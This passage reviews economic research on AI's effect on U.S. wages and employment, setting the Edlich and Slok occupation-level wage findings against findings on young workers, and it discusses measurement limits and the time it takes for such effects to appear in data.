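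The findings on pay are harder to reconcile. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using the Anthropic Economic Index to identify those where people use AI most. They estimate that real wage growth in these high-use occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023, and they detected no effect on employment. Among young workers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found that employment fell and base pay changed little.

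The findings may conflict partly because Edlich and Slok looked at whole occupations, where a fall in hiring among people in their early twenties would be hard to see. That doesn't explain the difference in pay, and there are reasons to doubt that AI caused the slowdown in pay growth they found. The slowdown was largest among low-paid and service workers, and absent among top earners, many of whom work in offices and use AI a lot. Low-paid workers had received unusually large raises during the labour shortages after the pandemic, so their pay growth might have slowed after 2023 even without AI.

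Gans points out that work can also change in ways that payroll records don't show. A software engineer who uses AI for routine debugging may spend the time saved on a project she enjoys, or work longer because her manager expects more. Her salary and official hours could stay the same in either case.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* explains that earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data because businesses first had to reorganise around them. It also warns that even sound conclusions about today's models could soon be obsolete.
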